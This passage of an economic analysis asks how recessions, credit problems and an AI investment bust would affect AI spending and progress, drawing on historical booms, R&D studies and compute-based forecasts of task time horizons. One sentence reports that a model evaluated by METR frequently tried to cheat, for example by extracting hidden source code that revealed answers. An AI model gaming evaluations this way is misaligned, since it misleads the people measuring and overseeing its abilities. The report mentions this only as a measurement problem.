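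| US defence research on AI, from about 1970 to 1975 | Congress wanted research with a direct military purpose, and some projects had disappointed DARPA | Recessions in 1969–70 and 1973–75 |
| British university research, 1973 | The mathematician James Lighthill reported that AI had failed to deliver what researchers promised | Growing strongly when the report appeared, then a recession |
| Sales of Lisp computers, 1987 | Customers switched to cheaper workstations | Growing |
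| Strategic Computing, 1987–88 | The federal budget crisis, and doubts about AI within DARPA | Growing |

Only the US defence cuts of the early 1970s fit the recession explanation reasonably well, and a change of policy explains them at least as well. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct link to a military function. DARPA then favoured projects with clear goals over open-ended AI research. The recession of 1973 to 1975 may have deepened the cuts, but we can't separate its effect from the policy's.

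Unmet promises contributed to most of the cuts. In 1966 and 1973, official reviews gave governments a reason to stop funding research that some officials already doubted. Money was short in the 1987 budget crisis, but because of the federal deficit and political limits on it, not a recession.

Fear of a rival could also restore funding quickly. Japan announced an ambitious AI project, the Fifth Generation, in 1981 and launched it in 1982. The United States was then in its deepest recession since the 1930s, yet DARPA had a billion-dollar programme ready within a year of the recovery.

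Five cuts are too few to show that recessions don't matter. Most of the money also came from a few government offices, where one sceptical manager could do great damage. Private companies depend on customers and investors, who react more directly to a downturn. Statistical studies of many companies and recessions are a better guide to how downturns affect private investment.

### The railway mania and the telecom bust

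Private investors paid for Britain's railways, and they invested heavily in the 1840s. Investment reached £44 million in 1847, according to The Property Chronicle. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7% of GDP, or about half of all investment in the country. Estimates of total investment over the whole mania range from 15% to about 40% of one year's GDP.

Investors usually paid a small deposit for British railway shares and owed the rest when the company asked for it. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending peaked two years later because companies kept calling in the money shareholders owed. Many shareholders had to sell other investments to pay. By 1849 railway shares had lost more than half their value. Companies proposed about 9,500 miles of line at the height of the boom and built about 6,200 miles of the lines Parliament approved from 1844 to 1846. Larger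 companies bought many of the failed lines and later ran them successfully.

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that investors could have foreseen the collapse, because reliable figures showed there wouldn't be enough demand. Odlyzko also studied a smaller railway boom in the 1830s that ended well for investors. Prices crashed but then recovered, and investors eventually earned better returns than the rest of the market.

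Telecom companies made a similar mistake about demand in the late 1990s. Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Carriers spent roughly $500 billion on their networks, but by 2001 customers were using less than a tenth of the fibre that companies had laid in America, according to *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, an opinion article in The Business Times.

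The carriers borrowed heavily, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent them money to buy more equipment. Revenue fell short of what the carriers needed to repay their debts, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, although accounting fraud also contributed to WorldCom's collapse. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what its network had cost. The new owner could charge much lower prices than the original owners because it didn't have to recover their spending.

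Dot-com companies, which sold goods or services online, mostly raised money by selling shares, so their failures hurt shareholders more than lenders. By 2002 the Nasdaq, a stock index that included many of them, had fallen almost 80%. The dot-coms left behind software, trained staff and a few lasting businesses such as Amazon, but much less physical infrastructure than the telecom companies.

The next table compares the railway and telecom booms with AI. The AI figures use the earlier spending forecasts for the five largest technology companies and assume US GDP of about $32 trillion. They slightly overstate AI's share of the US economy, because some of the data centres are abroad and some of the spending isn't on AI.

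| | Railways, 1840s | Telecoms, late 1990s | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment as a share of GDP | 7% at the peak | about 1% on average | about 2.5% in 2026 |
| Total as a share of one year's GDP | 15% to 40% | about 5% | about 8% from 2024 to 2027 |
| Main sources of money | partly paid shares | debt, supplier loans and shares | company profits, with growing debt |
| What would outlast a bust | track, tunnels and bridges | fibre and cable routes | buildings, power supply and a few years of chips |

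### What a bust would leave behind

Railway track and fibre stayed useful for decades, so demand had time to catch up. AI chips last only about three to six years, and The Business Times warns that they may cover their costs for as little as two. If demand took five years to recover from an AI bust, anyone who bought the chips cheaply might have to replace nearly all of them by the time customers returned.

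Most chips lose their value to newer chips before they stop working. If hardware gives 1.5x more compute per dollar each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a new chip that matches a three-year-old one costs 30% of the old chip's original price, and one that matches a six-year-old chip costs 9%. Old fibre, by contrast, became more useful after the telecom bust, because engineers could send more signals through it by replacing only the equipment at each end.

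The chips would still be useful for a while. A megawatt of AI chips costs about $35 million, while the electricity to run them costs about $0.7 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. An owner who had already paid for the chips, or had bought them from a bankrupt company, could rent them out for very little and still cover the power bill. University researchers and small developers might get more compute than they could have afforded during the boom. But if nobody bought replacements, the supply of compute would shrink within a few years.

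Data-centre buildings and power equipment last much longer. By the earlier cost estimates, they make up 30% to 36% of the cost of a new AI data centre. They could be worth more than their share of the cost suggests, since a developer who bought an empty building with a working grid connection would avoid some of the longest delays. Better models soon make most trained models obsolete, although trained models don't wear out and anyone can copy an open-weight one for almost nothing.

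### Who pays for AI now

The US government could speed up chip development in the 1960s because hardly anyone else was buying chips, whereas AI already has many other buyers. The government accounted for 37% of the chip market in 1968. If other customers kept paying Anthropic and OpenAI their combined run rate of $131 billion a year, the government would have to spend another $77 billion a year to account for the same share of the two companies' revenue. It could afford that only if it treated AI as one of its largest defence programmes. A smaller order could still matter to a new company or to a kind of AI that commercial customers didn't yet want.

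The AI winters are a poor guide for a similar reason. DARPA's $1 billion for Strategic Computing would be a little under $3 billion in today's money. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every two months in the first half of 2026. If DARPA stopped funding AI research now, it would hurt some university groups but barely affect the frontier labs.

The telecom bust is a closer comparison, but AI companies' data centres are busy, whereas most of the carriers' fibre was idle. The biggest spenders also have large profits from advertising, software and cloud services, so they could survive losses that would have bankrupted a carrier. However, some of today's demand comes from labs that pay with investors' money, and suppliers are again financing their customers. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases on a data-centre campus that will use its chips.

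The largest technology companies are also becoming more like the carriers as they borrow more. The Business Times reports that they sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. Bondholders can't force a profitable company to keep building, and shareholders may prefer that it stop. UBS forecasts that the five biggest spenders will invest an average of about $220 billion each in 2027. If a company spending that much halved its budget, the industry would lose about $110 billion in a year, more than DARPA could replace in decades.

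## What recessions do to research, technology spending and automation

A technology company might halve its AI budget because a recession has cut its profits, even if it still expects AI to be profitable. Economists have long disagreed about whether recessions should reduce research. Joseph Schumpeter thought downturns prepare the way for growth. In the modern version of his argument, a company gives up less by doing research in a recession. If an engineer's work on existing products brings in $10,000 a week in a boom but only $4,000 in a slump, moving the engineer to research costs $6,000 a week less in the slump. The opposing argument is that a recession also cuts the profits and credit that pay for research.

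### Research spending over the business cycle

Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, found that research and development (R&D) by US companies was procyclical (rising in expansions and falling in recessions) between 1954 and 2002. In almost every recession year, either R&D spending or the number of scientists and engineers working on R&D weakened. The main exception was the early 1980s, when R&D kept growing at its earlier rate.

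If a lack of credit caused this pattern, companies with plenty of cash should have escaped it. Barlevy found that R&D growth at publicly traded companies with at least $50 million in cash followed the economy even more closely than at the average company. This matters for AI because its biggest spenders are also large and rich. However, cash may still have had some effect. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, point out that in Barlevy's later estimates, a company's earlier cash flow affected how its R&D responded to the business cycle.

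Barlevy's explanation is that inventors fear imitation. Suppose an invention earns $100 million a year in a boom and $60 million a year in a recession that lasts two years. If rivals copy the invention after two years, launching it in the recession brings in $120 million instead of $200 million. If the invention stays profitable for 20 years, launching it in the recession loses only 4% of the total, and cheaper research could easily make up for that. The inventor could do the research in the recession and launch after it ends, but companies tend to patent new ideas soon after finding them.

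Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, tested whether companies do more R&D in booms because rivals soon copy their innovations. They concluded that R&D is procyclical, but van Giersbergen, van Garderen and Bun (2018) doubt part of their analysis. If the explanation is right, it should apply strongly to AI labs, because rivals often match a new model within months, so a lab's return depends heavily on what customers will pay this year. A company that expects AGI to bring a lasting advantage depends less on this year's sales, so it has less reason to cut research in a recession.

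R&D still falls less reliably in recessions than other investment does. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly (2026) measured how closely each kind of US private investment has followed output since 1950. The correlation is 0.73 for equipment and buildings and 0.45 for R&D. As a share of private output, R&D didn't fall much in most recessions and rose in several, including those of 2008 and 2020. The correlations show how regularly investment moves with output, not how far it falls, and R&D's share of output can rise even when R&D is falling, if output falls faster.

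Crouzet and Eberly think uncertainty explains part of the difference. A company learns about future construction costs or demand by waiting, but it can learn whether a research project works only by doing some of it. In their model, a company knows what a finished project will be worth, V, but not how much it will cost to finish. If the company learns about the cost only by investing, and doesn't discount future money, it should continue as long as the expected remaining cost is below:

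C* = (1 + ½σ²) × V

Here σ measures uncertainty about the cost. For a project worth $10 billion, the company should accept an expected cost of up to $10.8 billion if σ is 0.4, or $13.2 billion if σ is 0.8. These limits are higher than the project's value because the company can stop if the work goes badly. But a recession can also lower the project's value, V. If V falls to $8 billion as σ doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the limit is $10.6 billion, slightly lower than before the recession.

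In this model, an AI company's experiments are like R&D, while its data centres are more like ordinary buildings. In a recession, the company might therefore keep experimenting on the chips it has but postpone the next data centre. That would protect research until the experiments needed more compute.

### Companies that can't borrow

Aghion and colleagues studied credit problems among about 13,000 French firms, typically with around 30 employees, from 1993 to 2004. They treated a missed payment to a supplier as a sign of a credit problem. French banks must report these missed payments to a central system. Firms that missed a payment got smaller bank loans the next year.

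When sales fell 10%, R&D's share of investment rose by 0.2 percentage points, or about 4% of the average share, at firms that hadn't missed a payment. This fits Schumpeter's argument. At firms that had missed one, the share fell by about 0.25 points, or 5%. It rose by less than that when sales recovered, so repeated ups and downs would leave these firms doing less research overall.

The result for firms with credit problems is more reliable. Sales and investment can affect each other, so Aghion and colleagues also used changes in exchange rates and foreign demand to isolate the effect of sales. With this method, R&D's share no longer rose at healthy firms, but the difference between healthy firms and those with credit problems remained. Credit problems mattered only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, or that have few buildings and machines to offer as collateral. An AI lab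 that rents its compute resembles firms in those industries, although it is thousands of times larger.

Sedgley, Burger and Tan warn against assuming that problems at small firms change a country's total R&D much, because large companies may do most of the R&D and can probably borrow more easily.

### Venture capital

Start-ups often depend on venture capital, money from funds that buy shares in young companies. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compares patents from venture-backed companies with all others in a set of 2.68 million US patents from 1976 to 2017. These companies' share of patents fell by 5.6% in recessions, or about 0.2 percentage points. The fall was larger than the drop in venture investment alone would explain.

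The quality of start-ups' patents also fell. In normal times, a patent from an early-stage start-up is two percentage points more likely than one from a company without venture funding to be among the most cited 1%. In recessions, that lead shrinks to one point. The change came from which companies obtained money or started patenting, since individual companies didn't become less inventive. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession were largely unaffected.

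Howell and colleagues found that the number of early-stage deals fell by 30% in recessions and their value by 39%, but they found no clear fall in late-stage deals. Funds put more of their money into companies they had already invested in, partly because they worried about raising more money themselves. The estimates also suggest a large fall in the value of late-stage deals, but they are too imprecise to rule out chance. We therefore can't conclude that a recession would leave a lab like OpenAI unharmed, especially since most late-stage deals in the study were a tiny fraction of the size of its funding rounds.

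### Whether recessions speed up automation

A company can automate work in a recession without funding any research. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all of the fall in US routine employment since the mid-1980s happened around recessions. In routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly, people follow set procedures. Most of the lost jobs didn't return when the economy recovered.

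In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) looked for more direct evidence in nearly all US job vacancies posted online around the recession of 2007 to 2009. Employers raised skill requirements more in the cities the recession hit hardest. Investment in equipment also rose more in those cities, and in the companies that raised their requirements more. The largest changes were in routine office jobs. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that employers were replacing routine work with technology and hiring more skilled people to use it.

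Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel explain this with Schumpeter's argument. Suppose an AI system would save a company $1.5 million a year, but installing it disrupts work. During a boom, the disruption might cost $2 million in lost profit, which the savings would take 16 months to recover. In a recession it might cost only $0.5 million, which would take four months.

Employers may also have raised their requirements because many skilled people were looking for work, but Hershbein and Kahn found that the higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, when US unemployment had fallen to about 5%. The economists Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan argue that many of the lost jobs were in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in any recession. This is a stronger objection to Jaimovich and Siu's evidence than to Hershbein and Kahn's, since a slump in construction wouldn't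 by itself lead employers to invest more or ask for more skills in office jobs.

Less efficient companies may also have closed, which could raise the share of companies using a technology even if no company bought more of it. Hershbein and Kahn lean towards this explanation, according to Dutta, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine Biased Technological Change In Western Europe*, suggest that the effect of recessions on technological change is stronger where labour markets are less regulated, probably because the cost of hiring and firing falls more there in a recession.

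These studies mostly cover older software and machinery, so recessions may affect AI adoption differently. Companies can often adopt AI more easily in a recession because they can subscribe by the month, without a loan or a large initial payment. But a company will pay for fewer subscriptions if it has laid off some of the people who used them. If many people lost their jobs to AI at once, voters might also demand limits on its use.

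### How AI use could rise while frontier investment falls

AI use can grow without increasing spending on better models, because customers who want to save money can choose an older or open-weight model. Choosing one does little to fund the development of frontier models.

A lab might also have to take compute away from research to serve its customers. Suppose a lab uses 27% of its compute to serve customers and 66% for research and internal work, roughly as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026. If it can't add any compute for a year while customers' use grows by 50%, serving them will take about 40% of its compute, and research and internal work will have to shrink by about a fifth. Part of the extra revenue could pay for more compute, but that compute would take time to arrive.

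The opposite could also happen if a lab raised its prices or improved its software enough to serve more customers with the same chips. The lab's choice would depend on whether investors rewarded it for current profits or for the next model.

### How a recession would affect each kind of funder

Google had plenty of cash in the last long recession, and its revenue grew by about 9% in 2009. It still cut capex from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion that year, while its R&D spending stayed at about $2.8 billion. A year later it raised capex to $4.0 billion. A hyperscaler can therefore cut capex very quickly even if it has the money to keep building. Hyperscalers would find this harder today because they have signed far larger contracts, such as Meta's $825 billion of commitments. They also have less room to absorb a loss of advertising revenue. Alphabet already has negative free cash flow, so if its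 advertising income fell, it would have to borrow more, sell more shares or build less.

An indebted data-centre operator has even less choice. Suppose it receives $100 million a year in rent, spends $15 million on running costs and pays lenders $70 million. If rent falls by 20%, it is $5 million short. Long leases prevent such a fall while tenants keep paying, so the operator's main risk is that a tenant fails or doesn't renew. If it misses a debt payment, it will probably struggle to borrow for new buildings, as the French firms struggled to get loans.

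Loss-making labs depend on their customers and their investors. Howell and colleagues' results suggest that a lab is safer if it raised money just before a recession. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 would leave it well prepared for a downturn in early 2027, although it has large payments for computing due within a year. A new lab looking for its first investors would be in much more danger. Its failure would hardly change total AI spending, but might mean losing an unusual research idea that the large labs had ignored.

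Volatile markets can raise a trading firm's profits in a crisis. Virtu, a large US trading firm, lost about $100 million in 2019 and made a profit of about $1.1 billion in 2020, when the pandemic caused a short but severe recession. Such a firm could buy compute when others were selling. It would be less able to if it had also bet heavily on AI shares, as Jane Street's loss in July 2026 showed.

Governments lose tax revenue in a recession, but they can borrow and may want to support the economy. In 2009 the US stimulus law gave about $10 billion to the National Institutes of Health and $3 billion to the National Science Foundation. Other governments may cut research to reduce their deficits. Many set research targets as a share of GDP, such as the European Union's 3% target (Pellens, Peters and colleagues). If GDP falls by 4%, a government can cut research by 4% and still keep that share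 steady.

Trading firms and governments are unlikely to make up for a large spending cut by the technology companies. If the five biggest spenders invested 10% less in 2027 than UBS expects, the shortfall would be at least nine times what trading firms spend on compute in a year. A government could cover the shortfall if it treated AI as an emergency, but it would need time to agree on a budget and sign contracts.

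### How much of US growth comes from AI

AI spending has become large enough to affect the economy as well. Its contribution to annual growth is the rise in AI investment divided by the previous year's GDP. In an economy of $30 trillion, a rise of $300 billion contributes one percentage point. Commentators often divide this contribution by total growth to get AI's share, which therefore depends heavily on how the rest of the economy is doing. One point is 37% of growth if the economy grows by 2.7%, but 67% if it grows by 1.5%.

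The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis later attributed about two fifths of growth in the first nine months of that year to AI-related investment. The estimates differ partly because the later one includes the third quarter, when the economy grew quickly. Both also depend on which spending counts as AI. Official statistics for equipment and software include office laptops and accounting programs but not data-centre buildings.

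Imports make an even bigger difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If a US company buys a $30,000 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and US GDP doesn't change. If 60% of the extra $300 billion in the example went on imported equipment, AI would contribute only 0.4 percentage points of growth, or 15% of the total if the economy grew by 2.7%. Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth in 2025, largely because so much of the equipment was imported.

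Even a correct estimate of AI investment's share of growth doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the builders, electricians and lenders would have worked on other projects. But rising AI stock prices made many households richer and encouraged them to spend, and the investment figures don't include that spending.

### Whether an AI pullback would cause a recession

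Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% in 2028, but it thinks a pullback would slow US growth without causing a recession. We can test whether that is plausible using UBS's forecast that AI capex will rise by $400 billion in 2027, to $1.4 trillion. That increase would add 1.25 percentage points to growth if US GDP is $32 trillion and all the spending is on American products. If AI investment then stops rising, the economy loses that contribution even though companies are spending as much as before. The table shows how much lower growth would be in 2028 than in 2027.

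| AI investment in 2028 | No imports | 60% spent on imports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1.4 trillion | 1.3 points lower | 0.5 points lower |
| Falls by 10% | 1.7 points lower | 0.7 points lower |
| Halves | 3.4 points lower | 1.4 points lower |

If the US economy would otherwise grow by about 2%, it still grows in both columns of the table after a 10% fall in AI investment. Even if investment halves, growth stays positive as long as most of the equipment comes from abroad. Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips, would suffer more relative to their size. The table overstates the effect on the US because UBS's figures cover the whole industry, including data centres in other countries.

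The opposing view depends more on share prices than on data centres. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund, warned in 2025 that a stock market crash as severe as the one after the dot-com boom could cost American households over $20 trillion. She estimated that the resulting cut in their spending would lower growth by about two percentage points. Her estimate is reasonable if households spend about three cents less for each dollar they lose, which would reduce spending by $600 billion, or 1.9% of GDP.

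This, added to the 0.7 points from a 10% fall in AI investment, would be enough to cause a recession. Capital Economics' forecast is therefore reasonable for an orderly slowdown, but much less reliable if investors lose confidence and share prices collapse. The Federal Reserve could limit the damage by cutting interest rates. A recession could also reduce AI spending further as advertisers and cloud customers cut their budgets.

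### China's weak economy

China is a partial test of whether AI spending can continue in a weak economy. Its property market has been in a slump since 2021. Property investment fell by 10.6% in 2024, while total R&D spending rose by about 8%. Total investment in buildings and equipment also fell in 2025. But in February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. DeepSeek also built its best-known models during the slump.

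China's government wants companies to use AI more widely even though consumers are cautious. In August 2025 it set a goal of over 70% adoption for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Such a target can lead banks and local officials to support AI projects when other investment is falling, though it isn't evidence that companies will find AI useful.

However, China has had weak demand and falling prices without a recession in the official figures, which show growth of about 5% a year. The state also controls much of the banking system and can direct credit to industries it favours. US export controls also affect Chinese companies' AI spending by restricting the chips they can buy. China's experience shows that AI investment can continue through a long property slump when the state and a few rich companies want it to. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where AI companies depend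 much more on private investors.

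## How far a fall in funding would delay AI progress

If American investors pulled back, labs would get less compute than planned. The resulting delay to AGI would depend mainly on whether algorithms can keep improving without more compute and on how quickly spending recovers.

### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around METR's time horizon, here the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. The model links the two trends with two equations:

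Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. E there is the compute a lab uses for experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The second equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that labs have more ideas than they have compute to test, so extra researchers don't speed up progress. They chose this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. The assumption also rules out the kind of acceleration that Tadepalli simulated, in which AI systems speed up research without new chips.

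In the long run, algorithms in this model improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's research compute, then:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. A 1% rise in research compute therefore lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%, and nearly half of that comes through better algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

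They tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, though the gains tapered off slightly for the largest models. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

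The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–30 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
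| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones for longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 slips by one year, but a milestone due in 2032 slips by four.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model and let staff numbers keep growing. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes much more if each increase in compute helps less than the one before, as seems to happen with the largest Llama and Qwen models. The delay for one-week tasks then rises from two years to seven.

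### What the 2026 data change

Since 2024, time horizons have grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. Some measurements suggest they now double every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. In OpenAI's past data, research compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate, so under the model, compute would also have to grow about eightfold a year to sustain that pace. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, which would buy about 4.5 times as much compute if each dollar bought 1.5 times as much as before. With that growth, the model would predict a doubling about every five and a half months. More compute can therefore explain some of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

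The measurements are also much less reliable than they were. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's frequent attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) described the abilities most relevant to AI research as improving quickly but harder to measure.

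If we accept the 12-hour estimate, one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) are 3.8 doublings away. AI would reach them around May 2028 at the old pace, or May 2027 at the faster one. Both dates are before the model's 2029 trend date and before most of the slowdown it predicts, so a slowdown starting in 2028 might hardly delay this milestone, though it would still delay harder ones.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, questions whether these horizons reflect performance on real work. It reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's data predict. A few months of data from one company isn't enough to settle the question. But if real-world ability is growing slowly while compute grows quickly, each increase in compute adds less ability, and the longer delays in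 the appendix become more plausible.

The spending assumption has held up better. Forecasters at UBS and JPMorgan also expect growth in AI capex to fall sharply in 2028, though from a much higher level. A forecast in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest training systems of 2028 at 2 gigawatts instead of the 5 gigawatts that the 2022–2026 trend implies. In that forecast, labs reach 5 gigawatts by 2030, two years behind the trend even without a bust.

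The link between algorithmic progress and compute remains the most disputed assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that extra research labour may need more compute for experiments. It also cites the view that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, the link would be looser, because labs pay people to write data, though they can also spend a lot of compute generating it.

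### Halving spending for two years

The model describes slower growth in spending. A recession or an AI investment bust could make spending fall. We can estimate the effect on the stock of usable compute with this equation:

K(t + 1) = (1 − d) × K(t) + q(t) × I(t)

The stock of compute can keep growing even if companies halve their spending on it. Suppose the stock tripled last year to 100 units, of which 75 were new. Suppose also that 25% of the stock is lost each year as chips fail or become obsolete, and that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. If companies then halve their spending, they buy 75 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 56 units. They also keep 75 of the old 100, so the stock rises to 131. After a second year at the same low spending, it reaches 183.

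The stock grows when new purchases exceed losses, that is, when q × I > d × K. In the first year of this example, spending would have to fall by about 78% before the stock shrank. If the industry had been growing slowly, a smaller cut would be enough. For example, if last year's purchases had been only 30 units, half the spending would buy 22.5 units, which is less than the 25 lost.

Even a growing stock of compute can fall far behind the level labs had expected. The next table compares the halved spending with two alternatives and gives the delay at the end of the second year. In the first delay column, progress depends entirely on compute, as in the long-run version of Whitfill and colleagues' model. In the last column, algorithms improve 3x a year regardless of compute.

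| Spending without the cut | Stock without the cut | Stock with the cut | Delay if algorithms need compute | Delay if algorithms don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 309 | 183 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Doubles every year | 900 | 183 | 17 months | 9 months |

The true delay would probably fall between the last two columns, because labs could keep experimenting on the chips they had. Suppose that doubling experimental compute would double the speed of algorithmic progress. If that compute stopped growing, Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that algorithmic improvement would slow from 3.5x a year to about 2.2x in the next year and 1.5x in the year after.

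The delay depends just as much on what happens to spending after the cut. If spending would otherwise have stayed level and returns to that level in the third year, the 12-month delay shrinks to about six months a year later and three months the year after that, because the missing chips would have been losing value anyway and the new ones are cheaper. But if spending would otherwise have doubled every year, and only starts doubling again from its new low level, the 17-month delay grows to nearly two years and stays there. A short panic could therefore delay progress less than a mild but lasting loss of confidence.

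### What would shorten or lengthen the delay

If signed contracts limited the first year's cut to 25%, the 12-month delay in the table would shrink to about ten months. The equation also assumes that money spent this year provides usable compute next year. If it took longer, labs would notice the shortage later, and a brief cut might end before they noticed it.

A lab could also move compute from products to research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a lab at full speed that puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. To do as much capability research with 183 units of compute as with 309, this lab would have to raise that half to about 85%. Only 10% would be left for customers, and the lab would lose most of its revenue when it was already short of money, so a partial shift is more realistic.

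Labs might instead take over compute from other users. If the industry's total compute fell short by as much as in the example, OpenAI could keep to its original path by raising its share of the world's AI compute by about 70%, to between 17% and 25%. A well-funded lab could do this cheaply if weaker companies were selling their chips.

A bust could also slow the fall in chip prices by leaving chipmakers less money for research. If compute per dollar rose only 1.2x a year during the cut, the 12-month delay would become 17 months.

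The shortage could get worse if suppliers failed, and by late November 2026 lenders were worried about one supplier, CoreWeave. Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* reports that insurance against a CoreWeave default had reached 1,314 basis points, or $131,400 a year to insure $1 million of debt. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of such insurance also charge for taking the risk.

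One AI company's failure could spread to others because they finance one another. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. The deals depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If that revenue didn't arrive, working data centres would probably keep running under new owners, but half-built ones might stand empty for years.

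Losing researchers would also slow progress. The 45% figure in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix assumes that a lab keeps hiring as before. If hiring slows in proportion to compute, the figure rises to the full 50%. Labs pay staff partly in shares, so a falling share price makes it harder to keep them. Anthropic's shares lost more than 20% within a day of its public listing, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. A one-day fall won't make most staff leave, but some may leave if their shares stay low for years.

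### Whether investors would turn labs from research to products

Some people expect a funding squeeze to change what labs work on as well as how much they spend. They argue that most investors hope to own the next Google and care little about AGI. These investors tolerate losses while money is plentiful, but they will want profits when it runs short. A lab will then move its engineers from building an automated AI researcher to building customer-service agents that it can sell next quarter.

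Suppose a lab that uses 66% of its compute for research, as Anthropic recently did, has to cut that share to 40%. It would lose about two fifths of its research compute even if its total compute stayed the same. In the level-spending case above, this would set research compute back by about a year.

But labs differ in how much they would need to cut. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have eliminated its operating loss by cutting its research and internal computing by about 12%, if revenue had stayed the same. OpenAI's compute budget is about as large as its revenue, so it would have to cut much more.

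Research and product work also overlap. An agent that writes software for customers can help a lab's own researchers, and the revenue pays for more compute. A lab short of funding might therefore drop only its most speculative projects. Those cuts would delay AGI most if it needs an idea that today's products don't use.

The opposing side points out that recent financial crises had little visible effect on research output. The numbers of papers, patents and researchers didn't fall noticeably, and neither did the size of AI models or the strength of chess programs. This fits the evidence that R&D falls less reliably than other investment in recessions.

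Past research output is weak evidence about today's labs, though, because AI research used to be cheap. In 2008 a university group could do leading work on a few computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computing for the largest training runs costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Without that money, a lab can't do such a run, however many researchers it keeps. The report warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and that progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

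The dot-com crash is a poor test for the same reason. Andrew Odlyzko told Transformer in *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that the dot-com bubble involved little real investment. Software researchers could carry on after the crash because their work didn't depend on new fibre-optic cables. A fall in data-centre construction would affect AI researchers much more directly.

Investors would probably push labs towards products, but mostly the labs that depend on outside money. The technology giants and the most profitable labs could keep their research going for longer, and if they bought chips and hired people from other labs, total progress would slow less than total spending.

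### An early estimate of derailment by depression

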